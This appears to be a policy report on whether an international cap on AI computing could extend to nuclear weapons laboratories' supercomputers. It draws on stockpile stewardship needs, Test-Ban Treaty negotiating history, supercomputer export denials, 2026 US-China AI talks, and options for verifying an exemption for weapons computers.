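In 2003 capacity was the more urgent shortage, with demand at twice what the machines could supply. According to the study, if a 24 percent budget cut delayed the next two large computers, the laboratories could put off the biggest jobs at moderate risk. The serious danger was that total capacity would fall below a third of demand while engineers were refurbishing one major weapon and qualifying parts of another.

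According to the study, the biggest jobs may not teach designers the most. Designers learn how a weapon behaves by changing one setting at a time and rerunning the calculation, but a run that takes months gives only one answer. Many separate runs are also easy to divide among small clusters. For the B61-11, a bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding, Zimmerman and Dorn report 23,000 such runs to check that its structure would survive a range of conditions.

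Hero calculations, the most demanding simulations, would not fit under a cap. The largest in the table needs about 600 terabytes of memory for one problem, which a laboratory could not usefully spread over clusters with slow links. The 2003 study projected that the most demanding jobs would need a petaflop machine within ten years and that their needs would keep growing after that. A cap would therefore leave a large part of the workload unaffected but make the hero calculations cruder, slower or impossible.

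### Inspecting and rebuilding proven designs

Several weapons scientists have argued that the country doesn't need such a deep understanding of a warhead if it keeps building the same one. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, made this case to Congress in a 1987 report, before ASCI existed. Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Bob Peurifoy, a former vice president of Sandia, took broadly similar positions. So did the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group whose analyst criticised ASCI in 1999. Under their approach, technicians would take apart a sample of warheads each year, replace worn parts with close copies and leave the tested nuclear design unchanged.

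The history of the W88, a submarine warhead that is among the most modern in the American stockpile, gives this view some support. Zimmerman and Dorn note that the desktop computer on which they wrote their paper, with 512 megabytes of memory, was comparable to the Cray supercomputer on which designers developed the W88. Those designers could also test the weapon, but copying a tested weapon exactly requires no new design calculations.

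The laboratories' main reply is that nobody can make an exact copy. George Miller and two Livermore colleagues told Congress this in 1987, in answer to Kidder. According to the Department of Energy's history of the computing programme, some Cold War production processes are no longer affordable or even possible, because people have lost the old methods or safety and environmental rules forbid them. When plutonium core production moved from Rocky Flats in Colorado to Los Alamos, both processes and materials changed, so someone had to show that the new cores would perform like the old ones.

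The research on plutonium has helped the critics, because old cores that still work don't have to be replaced with copies. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' findings and concluded that the plutonium in most types of primary would last more than 100 years, somewhat longer than the laboratories' own estimate. In 2009 it reviewed life extension and found that the existing warheads could last for decades more, with no expected loss of confidence, if the laboratories continued with similar methods, which included a good deal of simulation. By 2019 JASON was more concerned about plutonium, and it urged the NNSA to study ageing more seriously and to restart production of cores as quickly as possible.

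Both sides accept that replacement parts will differ slightly from the originals, so someone must judge whether the difference matters. How much computing that takes depends on how much room for error the warhead has. The National Academies committee describes how the laboratories measure this by dividing a margin by the uncertainty in their estimates. The margin is the distance between how a stage of the weapon should perform and the point at which the next stage would become unreliable. If the margin is 10 units and the uncertainty is 4, the ratio is 2.5.

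Better simulations and experiments might raise that ratio to 5 by halving the uncertainty. Engineers might also reach 5 by doubling the margin, which can take much less computing. Many primaries contain a mixture of deuterium and tritium gas that boosts the fission reaction, and Zimmerman and Dorn suggest that extra plutonium or a different gas mixture can make an unreliable design robust. They warn that extra plutonium might make the weapon less safe in an accident.

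The military could also reduce the computing needed by relaxing some requirements for its weapons. Schwitters and colleagues found that some of the most demanding simulations came from requirements written for the Cold War. Certain warheads had to work after extreme cold, near the explosions of other American warheads, or in the path of nuclear-tipped interceptors. Some also had to offer a choice of yields. The researchers asked whether simple temperature control could replace the cold-weather requirement. They left the decision to the Pentagon and the White House, but pointed out that keeping every requirement would take more computing power.

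The study also examined a complaint that stewardship had become a collection of interesting science projects. The largest share of ASCI's computing went to "baselining", simulating many old nuclear tests with one consistent set of physics. Ordinary faults, such as leaks and loose wires, usually needed much less computing. Critics proposed concentrating on those faults and on refurbishing particular weapons.

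Livermore argued that refurbishment alone required much faster computers. For the W80, a cruise missile warhead, it projected that finishing one important run in two weeks would take several petaflops. Its best computer at the time had a peak of 12.3 teraflops. Schwitters and colleagues found this persuasive, although the details are in a classified appendix and Livermore itself had defined two weeks as the reasonable time. They added that some refurbishment problems might be solved more directly, without a complete understanding of the weapon.

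The critics are probably right that the laboratories could maintain the existing warheads with much less computing than they want, especially if the government accepted larger margins and fewer requirements. The critics' case for going back to the computers of the 1980s is weaker, because the people who judged small changes to warheads at that time could settle a serious doubt with a nuclear test.

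### Doubts that a computer can't settle

Some people reject the claim that any computer can replace a test. C. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia, told a House committee in 1996 that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosions at the level of physical principles. A faster computer can only solve the equations scientists give it. Opponents of the test ban raised the same doubt in 1999.

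Explosive tests could confirm suspected faults in a warhead. According to Zimmerman and Dorn, scientists suspected that the W80 would not work properly after a long, cold flight under the wing of a B-52 bomber. The laboratories changed the weapon after an underground test confirmed the problem.

Schwitters and colleagues thought ASCI essential, but they also wrote that "No foreseeable calculation can substitute for experiment." They gave the example of a shock wave passing through metal. Metals consist of small crystals, typically 10 to 100 microns across, that respond differently in different directions. A simulation that followed the shock through each crystal in an object 10 centimetres wide would need about 10^15 cells. At 100 bytes a cell, that is about 18 times El Capitan's memory. Even with a big enough machine, nobody would know how the crystals in a particular warhead were arranged.

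The study did not call for new nuclear tests. The experiments it discussed included non-nuclear ones, and it argued that computers were best used to develop designers' judgement. If that is correct, a cap would hurt the laboratories less than a comparison of machine sizes suggests, because some doubt would remain whatever computer they used. Someone who thinks only a nuclear test can remove that doubt will want tests with or without a cap, but a smaller computer would give them another argument for testing.

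### Old warheads and new ones

A country needs more computing as its weapon designs move further from those it has tested, because codes tuned to the old tests become less reliable. The National Academies committee sees the same problem with foreign weapons. If Russia or China has built something unlike an American design, the United States has no test data to adjust a simple model of it.

Not all new weapons need the largest machines, though. In 2002 Zimmerman and Dorn outlined how the United States could develop, without a nuclear test, a new low-yield bomb for attacking buried targets. Designers would start with an old nuclear artillery shell, which has already been through accelerations like those of hitting the ground, and use simulation to change its nuclear parts as little as possible. Engineers would then set off the explosive in a copy with harmless material in place of the plutonium,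 drop a second copy from the air, dig it out and fire that too. A final drop would check that the explosive went off at the right depth.

Most of the evidence in that plan comes from physical experiments. The fastest computers then available or on order were Livermore's White, at 12.3 teraflops, and Los Alamos's Q, which was due to reach 30. The two authors thought any design certified this way should stay close to ones that had already exploded successfully and use generous amounts of explosive and plutonium.

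In 2003 Schwitters and colleagues listed new weapon concepts among the possible uses of ASCI's computers, but saw no sign that this work was then taking up much computer time. The NNSA's plans have since become more ambitious and now include using AI in warhead design. A cap that stopped the laboratories from running their largest simulations would therefore interfere more with work on new weapons than with the upkeep of old ones.

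### Sixteen H100s and the 2004 target

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so a weapons laboratory could run one without admitting inspectors. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 67 trillion double-precision operations a second, so 16 of them total slightly over one petaflop. That is about ten times ASCI's target for 2004 and matches the speed that the JASON study projected the most demanding weapons calculations would need by 2013.

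The H100's rating applies to matrix multiplication, for which the chip has special units. Most physics codes could reach at most about half that speed. ASCI's codes achieved between 0.5 and 15 percent of their machines' peak speed, according to Schwitters and colleagues. But the old target was also a peak speed, so 16 H100s are still several times faster than the target on paper.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory (80 gigabytes each), while Purple had roughly 50 terabytes of memory. Purple used ordinary memory, so a fairer comparison includes the ordinary memory in the H100s' servers, typically 2 terabytes for every eight chips. That brings the total to about 5 terabytes, a tenth of Purple's.

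Livermore's figures put the memory needed for neutron calculations at 40 to 240 kilobytes a cell. At that rate, the fast memory of 16 H100s would hold a cube 175 to 320 cells wide, while Purple could have held one 590 to 1,080 cells wide. The 16 chips would have room for the 1999 simulation of a primary, and could probably repeat that 20-day calculation in a few hours. They could also do most of the routine two-dimensional work in the table and the smallest of the three-dimensional jobs, but the larger three-dimensional jobs would not fit in their memory.

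A laboratory could avoid the shortage by not using H100s. The draft's formula for comparing chips counts operations and bits, but not memory. Purple's 100 trillion 64-bit operations a second make it equivalent to about 0.4 of an H100, so Livermore could rebuild the whole machine, including its memory, and stay far below the threshold. A cluster of ordinary processors could reach about 4 petaflops in double precision before monitoring began, as long as the processors had no special units for low-precision arithmetic. The laboratory could give the cluster as much memory as it could afford. Under the draft's formula, such a cluster would be no better for training AI than 16 H100s.

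So even a very strict threshold would leave room for the computing that ASCI sought in the 1990s. But the laboratories might not be able to do their present work with that much computing. They regarded 100 teraflops as a starting point, and their codes now contain more physics. One of the hero calculations in the National Academies report took 5.8 days on three-quarters of Sierra, a Livermore machine with a peak of about 125 petaflops. At the same efficiency, a 4-petaflop cluster would need about four and a half months. A laboratory might accept that wait for an occasional question about an old warhead, but probably not for a new design that needed many such runs.

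Raising the limit to accommodate the hero calculations would also allow more AI computing. About 7,500 H100s would have enough fast memory for the largest hero run in the table. At 40 percent utilisation, the same cluster could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run in about four days.

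## Whether nuclear-armed states would accept limits on weapons computing

Even if a laboratory could maintain its warheads with a smaller computer, its government would still have to agree to the limit. No nuclear-armed government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept an AI cap that covered its weapons computers. None has had to, because such caps exist only in proposals from researchers and campaigners. The best evidence is how these governments handled similar questions in the past.

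In 1995 and 1996, some of the countries negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) tried to outlaw simulation and other ways of developing warheads without exploding them. The United States has also refused several times to let other countries' weapons programmes buy large computers, and those countries' reactions give some idea of how much they valued the machines.

### The attempt to ban simulation

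Diplomats negotiated the CTBT at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. According to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, the early arguments were about small explosions. The United States wanted to permit explosions equal to four or five pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted 10 to 200 tons. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. ADST adds that the five declared nuclear powers (these four and Britain) generally agreed that the treaty should not reduce their stockpiles.

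Many other countries suspected that the five nuclear-weapon states would stop exploding weapons but keep improving them in laboratories. In 1994, India asked for a ban on every nuclear explosion but not on laboratory work. Its position hardened in May 1995, after the parties to the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely without a timetable for disarmament. China conducted a nuclear test within days of the decision, and France soon announced that it would resume testing.

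On 27 June 1995 India and Indonesia both proposed a wider ban. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, reports that Indonesia wanted to prohibit all nuclear testing, "including laboratory tests and simulations". The leading draft, from Australia, banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) explains that Indonesia's proposal removed the first "explosion", so that testing a weapon would be illegal whether or not anything exploded. Indonesia's wording did not mention computers, so the parties would still have had to agree that running a weapons code counted as a test.

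India's draft would instead have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fissile or fusion material, with chemical explosives or by other means. The ban would have covered subcritical experiments and laser-driven fusion, but not computer simulations, which release no nuclear energy.

The record is muddled on this point. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reports that it was India that wanted the word "explosion" dropped, and that simulation would then have come under the ban. The Acronym Institute's account, which quotes both texts, attributes the deletion to Indonesia. (Johnson co-founded the institute and reported from Geneva throughout the talks, so its account is not independent of hers. She had also campaigned for a test ban.)

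India objected to simulation in its speeches. In January 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that refining warheads with "innovative technologies" after the ban would be contrary to the spirit of the test ban treaty, as the Acronym Institute recorded at the time. The 1963 treaty had banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which pushed testing underground, and India did not want the new treaty to push it into laboratories. In August, according to a United Nations press release (1996), India warned that subcritical tests, advanced simulation and laser ignition would lead to "fourth generation nuclear weapons". It pointed out that the simulations would draw on data from earlier explosions. The countries that had tested most would therefore gain most from simulation.

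### Why the nuclear powers refused

Some of the resistance was to India's drafting. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided its text. Johnson lists three faults: the text would have permitted "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed; banned a type of fusion research that India wanted to pursue; and bound governments in places they did not control. India offered to revise the draft and asked critics to help, but Western delegations did not reply. They preferred to build on Australia's wording.

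Verification was a more serious objection. Seismometers around the world can detect an underground explosion, but no similar network could detect a calculation. To check a ban on laboratory work, inspectors would have had to watch weapons laboratories and test sites around the clock, which most governments would have refused. India had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but by 1996 it was arguing that the limits of verification should not decide what the treaty banned.

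The American government also had a domestic reason not to ban simulation. In August 1995 President Clinton overruled officials who wanted to keep tests of up to 500 tons and accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions. In return, he announced safeguards that included a well-funded stewardship programme for the laboratories. Johnson describes the decision as a trade-off to appease critics in the laboratories and win support in Congress and the Pentagon. If Clinton had banned simulation, he would have withdrawn what he had just offered in exchange for the tests.

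In February 1996 Indonesia withdrew its proposal and accepted the Australian wording, on the understanding that this would "ban all types of nuclear tests in all environments for all time". A few months later Egypt took up the abandoned text, followed by Iran, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, all frustrated by American plans for subcritical tests. They too gave up after the chairman of the talks used the Australian wording in two successive drafts. India kept pressing for its own version to the end of the talks.

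Thirteen of the non-aligned countries then sought a commitment in the treaty's preamble, which explains its aims, that a test ban "should end the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States rejected this as an aim of the treaty but were reluctantly willing to describe it as a consequence. The final preamble therefore recognises that ending explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of "advanced new types". It does not oblige any country to stop improving its weapons by other means.

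Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which uses wording proposed by Australia, commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent any on territory it controls, and not to encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The treaty does not restrict simulation, and the signatories have also treated subcritical experiments and laser fusion as legal.

India was a poor leader for the campaign. It refused to negotiate a joint text with the other non-aligned countries and would discuss its proposals only with the five nuclear powers. The three Western powers said they would not strengthen the preamble unless India promised to sign. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) covers the session on 20 June, where India and Iran complained that the treaty no longer seemed comprehensive. India announced that day that it would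 not sign, and for the first time gave its own security as a reason. It then blocked the treaty in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

India objected most strongly to the rule that the treaty could not take effect until India ratified it, and simulation was a lesser complaint. But India's warning about simulation now looks more accurate than the American reply. John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that maintaining existing designs was "a far cry" from developing new ones with confidence. The American laboratories now expect to certify a new warhead without a nuclear test, though it is not the radically different kind of weapon that India described.

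This precedent applies only partly to AI. Indonesia wanted to restrict simulation because it helped to develop weapons. An AI cap would restrict large computers for a different reason, so a government could accept one without conceding that its nuclear work was illegitimate. But the cap would still take away computing power that the laboratories received in return for giving up tests, and American laboratories would probably ask for compensation again.

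The test ban also shows that nuclear-armed governments can change their minds. In early 1995 all five wanted an exception for small or civil explosions, but by the summer of 1996 they had agreed to a treaty that bans both. Public pressure was part of the reason. Johnson reports that 137 members of Congress signed letters asking for a complete ban, that supporters sent the administration more than 35,000 messages, and that shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine.

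The JASON scientists also helped by concluding that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use in keeping the stockpile safe, which let the Energy Department argue that the country would lose little without them. Supporters of an AI cap would have an easier time if a similar group reached the same conclusion about the largest computers. But JASON's 2003 study found the weapons computers essential.

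Negotiators of an AI treaty might copy the compromise that settled China's demand for an exception for civil nuclear explosions. China would not give up the idea, so the test ban treaty allows a conference of the parties to consider permitting such explosions ten years or more after the treaty takes effect. Every party would have to agree, first at that conference and again at another to amend the treaty. This let China say it had kept the possibility open, while the other parties could be almost certain that the explosions would never be permitted. An AI treaty could similarly give weapons laboratories the right to ask later for a larger computer than its cap allows.

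### How they have treated inspectors

Monitoring weapons computers under a treaty would require governments to let outsiders near some of their most secret buildings. Governments have tended to favor intrusive inspection more when they expected it to apply to other countries.

In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty banning chemical weapons. When the Soviet Union later accepted the idea, the American government backed away from it, and in 1991 proposed much weaker and slower inspections. Johnson reports that some people think the original offer was meant to embarrass the Soviet Union, which nobody expected to agree. Others attribute the retreat to the defence and intelligence agencies and the chemical industry, which paid more attention once a treaty looked achievable. Johnson thinks some of the opponents may well have been protecting nuclear sites.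 The final treaty allows inspections at short notice, under an Anglo-Australian compromise that lets the host country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The same arguments came up in the test-ban talks. The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade within days. China objected that inspections could be used for espionage, and joined India, Pakistan and Israel in arguing that they should be a last resort. Israel, which usually sided with the United States, wanted the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive facilities altogether, because it feared that hostile neighbours would ask to see its nuclear site at Dimona. Russia also wanted to be able to exclude part of an area if it could show that the part was unconnected with the suspicious event. Australia and Canada proposed openness measures at former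 nuclear test sites even when nothing suspicious had happened, but the nuclear-weapon states opposed the idea and it was dropped.

The five eventually agreed to inspections when they signed the treaty. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve each inspection, so no single government has a veto, and the inspected country can shield secret equipment. But those inspections would be rare visits to the scene of a suspected explosion, while an AI treaty might require permanent monitoring of a computer used for warhead work.

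### Computers that the United States withheld

France was the first of three nuclear powers to have trouble buying American computers. In the mid-1960s the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, was trying to develop a hydrogen bomb and wanted large American machines, including the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. The American government had a policy of not helping the French nuclear force, so it delayed the export licences. The 1963 test ban treaty also required it not to encourage tests in the atmosphere, which France began conducting in the Pacific in 1966.

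That year President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. Its motives included the refusal and General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, the leading French manufacturer. The state-backed company created under the plan never competed well with IBM and lost its independence within ten years. France nevertheless exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. French accounts suggest that the main cause of delay was not knowing how to compress the second stage, rather than a shortage of computing. A CEA physicist supplied the missing idea in 1967.

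The refusal probably had more effect on industrial policy than on France's nuclear weapons program. French governments have tried ever since to keep a domestic supplier of supercomputers. Bull eventually recovered and built the CEA's weapons computers, and in 2025 the state agreed to buy the business from its parent, Atos.

With the test ban, Russia's two warhead laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, also wanted American supercomputers, for the same purpose as the American laboratories. Russian officials suggested that this help was part of the treaty bargain, but the US government did not approve the sales. In January 1997 the atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the laboratories had obtained American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold four to Snezhinsk in 1996, and IBM computers had reached Sarov through a reseller. American prosecutors pursued both companies.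 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

These computers were far less powerful than the ones the American laboratories were buying. Russia was willing to embarrass Washington to get them, which suggests that Russian weapons scientists found even modest machines useful. Russia had signed the test ban a few months before, and it ratified the treaty in 2000 without getting the help it asked for.

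China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on an American export blacklist since 1997. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added three Chinese supercomputing centres and the military university that had designed their machines. The department said it believed the computers were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

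China replaced the banned American chips with its own. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, built entirely with Chinese processors, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer, at 93 petaflops. The upgraded Tianhe-2 later ran on Chinese accelerator chips too. Chinese engineers had already been working on such processors for years, and the American ban sped up that work. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that the weapons laboratory had bought Intel and NVIDIA chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years despite the ban, often through resellers.

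The restrictions have since spread from supercomputers to AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that China can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

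All three countries kept working on their weapons while the United States denied them computers that it went on using itself. This doesn't show that they would reject a cap, because a country that resented limits imposed by an export ban might accept them in a treaty that also bound its rivals. The denials are better evidence about enforcement. If a cap depended on control of American chips, a large country that disliked its terms would have a reason to make its own chips, and China has already shown that it can do this for physics computing.

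### What each country would lose

An equal cap would affect countries very differently, depending on how big their weapons computers are, how much they rely on them, and how much they learned from past tests. The test counts in the table add up to TASS's world total. They treat devices exploded together as one test, which makes the Indian and Pakistani figures look low.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Weapons computing known publicly |
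|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | El Capitan and others, with two more on the way |
| Russia | 715 (all Soviet) | Machines at Sarov and Snezhinsk, with few details |
| France | 210 | CEA machines, some in the public ranking |
| Britain | 45 | Machines at Aldermaston, bought from American companies |
| China | 45 | Little, though its civilian machines are among the fastest |
| North Korea | 6 | None |
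| India | 3 | Modest machines at its main nuclear research centre |
| Pakistan | 2 | None |
| Israel | None acknowledged | None |

The United States would lose the most computing. It has the largest known weapons computer, El Capitan, its officials rely on simulation when they certify the warheads each year, and it wants new designs. A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall just below even the lower of the two estimates of El Capitan's size. France's fastest listed weapons machine has well under a tenth of El Capitan's speed and would probably not be affected. American negotiators could reasonably object that a uniform cap would in practice be a limit on the United States.

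But the United States also has the most test data to rely on, because it conducted half of all nuclear tests. If it paused work on new designs, it could probably keep its existing ones in service.

Russia might lose the least of the five. Western analysts generally believe that it replaces its warheads with newly made copies every 10 to 15 years, while the United States tries to keep old ones working for decades. A country that keeps making the same tested design has less need to predict how aging warheads will behave. Russia also has few large AI sites, and its supply of advanced chips worsened sharply after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the Taiwanese company that made its best processors stopped deliveries. Russia would worry more about inspection than about a cap on size, which would do it little harm and might slow the American laboratories.

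France depends heavily on simulation because it has left itself few alternatives. It dismantled its Pacific test site after its last test, in January 1996, and ratified the CTBT in 1998. It then set up a programme called Simulation, which is similar to the American programme but smaller, and combines the CEA's supercomputers with an X-ray machine and a giant laser. France used its last tests to gather data for a deliberately robust design, and its current submarine warhead is based on that design. France would therefore care a lot about where negotiators set a cap. It could comfortably accept one above the capacity of the CEA's machines, and might even welcome a limit on the Americans.

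Britain has conducted only 45 tests, about half of them in Nevada with the United States. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries share information on warhead design, so Britain can draw on more than its own tests. It is developing a replacement for its only warhead, which it intends to certify without a nuclear test. Its computers at Aldermaston are much smaller than El Capitan, so a high cap would not affect them. A low cap would probably make Britain even more dependent on American help.

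China has conducted only 45 nuclear tests, as few as Britain, and has no partner like the United States. It therefore has less test data to guide it when a design changes, and better physics models could make up for some of that. China is also expanding its arsenal quickly. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs without becoming supercomputing powers, whereas China has become one while preparing to more than double its stockpile. The supercomputer that overtook El Capitan in June 2026 is Chinese, although nothing public connects it with weapons work.

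Of the five states, China would probably suffer the largest loss that it could not make up for. The United States would give up more computing, but it could return to designs it had tested many times. This judgement is uncertain because China publishes little about its weapons computers. If its warheads are all close copies of ones it tested in the 1990s, it may need the computers less than this judgement implies.

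A cap would have little effect on India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now. None of them is known to have a weapons computer large enough to be affected by most proposed limits, although the very low threshold in the MIRI draft would cover even modest machines. They might gain if a cap stopped the larger powers from moving further ahead. Fairness could be a greater obstacle. India has refused to join the NPT since the 1960s because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India would have the same complaint about an AI treaty that exempted those five countries' weapons computers but monitored its own.

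Each country would also want to know that its rivals were bound. In 1996 Pakistan argued that no country could be expected to accept a restraint if another kept the right to test. Britain, Russia and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that the CTBT should not take effect until every country able to test had ratified it. This condition made the ban fairer in principle, but it has kept the treaty out of force for 30 years. The United States and China could avoid such a delay by starting an AI cap between themselves, but the other seven nuclear-armed states would then have no obligation to limit their machines.

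### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). The countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

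Specialists interviewed by Voice of America expected the US-China talks to produce a system for reporting incidents, not a general agreement on controlling AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the modest results in September might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

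Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A president with that view would be unlikely to propose a cap on civilian clusters, and even less likely to propose one on nuclear weapons computers.

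Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and both said relations should stay stable, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions would test how long the friendlier mood could last.

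The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and a vaguer one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and make sure that it "remains under human control".

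This rule governs how AI is used and would not restrict how much computing a weapons laboratory may own or what it may simulate. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on something similar in November 2024, when they said humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed government gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge, and the promise requires no inspectors. Neither government mentioned weapons computers or limits on cluster size in the public accounts of the September and November meetings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

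## What an exemption would do to verification

Some nuclear-armed governments might sign a cap on AI clusters only if it exempted their weapons computers. The other parties would have to judge whether those computers were still simulating warheads or had started training AI. Negotiators could leave the machines out of the treaty, let inspectors into the computer hall under strict rules, or settle on something in between. Whether an arrangement is good enough depends on how small a violation inspectors need to catch.

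### How small a diversion matters

A laboratory could break the cap while continuing its weapons work by training on a small part of El Capitan. The table shows how long that part would take to reach various training totals, assuming as before that each chip matches an H100 and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Share of El Capitan | Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
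| 0.1 percent | 45 | 66 days | 1.8 years | 180 years |
| 1 percent | 445 | 6.6 days | 66 days | 18 years |
| 10 percent | 4,454 | 16 hours | 6.6 days | 1.8 years |
| All | 44,544 | 1.6 hours | 16 hours | 66 days |

To enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to notice within two months that the laboratory had switched 1 percent of El Capitan to AI training. If the laboratory was adapting an existing model, for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP, they would have less than a week. If the ban instead began at 10^26 FLOP, 1 percent of El Capitan would need 18 years to reach it, and the machine will probably be retired long before then.

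To be sure that no prohibited run can finish within a year, inspectors could miss at most about 80 of El Capitan's chips (0.2 percent) under a limit of 10^24 operations, or about 8,000 (18 percent) under a limit of 10^26.

Most research on verification assumes violations larger than those inspectors would have to catch under the MIRI limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A diversion of 445 chips for 66 days would involve too few chips, and a diversion of 4,454 chips would be too brief, since it would pass 10^24 FLOP in a week. The methods might still catch such diversions, but they were not designed to.

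### Four ways to write the exemption

Full exclusion would leave weapons computers out of the treaty, much as the EU's AI Act leaves out military systems. Other governments would still have satellites, spies and the laboratories' press releases. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that such sources can show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. Full exclusion would also make the count of chips elsewhere less reliable. Inspectors could trace a shipment from the factory to Livermore, but the laboratory could then send the chips to another secret site without their knowledge.

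If the site were declared and had a ceiling, the other parties would know where the machine is and how large it may be, but not what it was doing. They could still calculate the worst case. If the ceiling matched El Capitan's present size, the laboratory would need at least 66 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and 22 months to reach 10^27. Those limits might satisfy a government worried only about very large training runs.

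A limit on the number of chips would soon be out of date. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four times the H100. If Livermore replaced every chip in El Capitan with a Rubin, the machine's capacity for AI would quadruple with the same number of chips.

A ceiling on power would last longer. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubins, so El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts would support about 11,900. Together they would roughly match El Capitan in 16-bit arithmetic and be more than twice as fast in 8-bit. Negotiators would have to set the ceiling carefully, because El Capitan's power draw varies. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that it can draw up to about 35 megawatts. A ceiling at that level would leave room for about 8,000 more of El Capitan's current chips, enough to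 reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

Monitoring from outside the machine would use meters on the power supply, cameras at the doors and perhaps devices on the network cables. Under managed access, inspectors would also enter the hall, but only by agreed routes and with sensitive equipment covered.

| Design | What other parties would know | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Whatever satellites, spies and public statements reveal | Any training, and any transfer of chips to another site |
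| Declared site with a ceiling | Location and maximum capacity | Any training within the ceiling |
| Monitoring from outside | Capacity, power use and perhaps traffic patterns | Small or disguised training runs |
| Managed access | All of this, plus a physical count of chips and cables | Training inside a program they may not read |

Governments might also start with a loose exemption and tighten it. Harack and colleagues suggest letting each state exempt a few sites or jobs from some checks, with a limit that could fall over time. They point out that other states would still learn something from the number and size of the exemptions, such as how much computing goes to military AI.

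Another option is a cryptographic escrow, in which a laboratory would deposit a coded record of its job logs that it couldn't later alter, then reveal the contents after an agreed delay. But a prohibited run might take only days, and a false log could go undiscovered for years. American law also sets no date by which secret weapon data must become public, so the laboratory might never be free to reveal the whole log.

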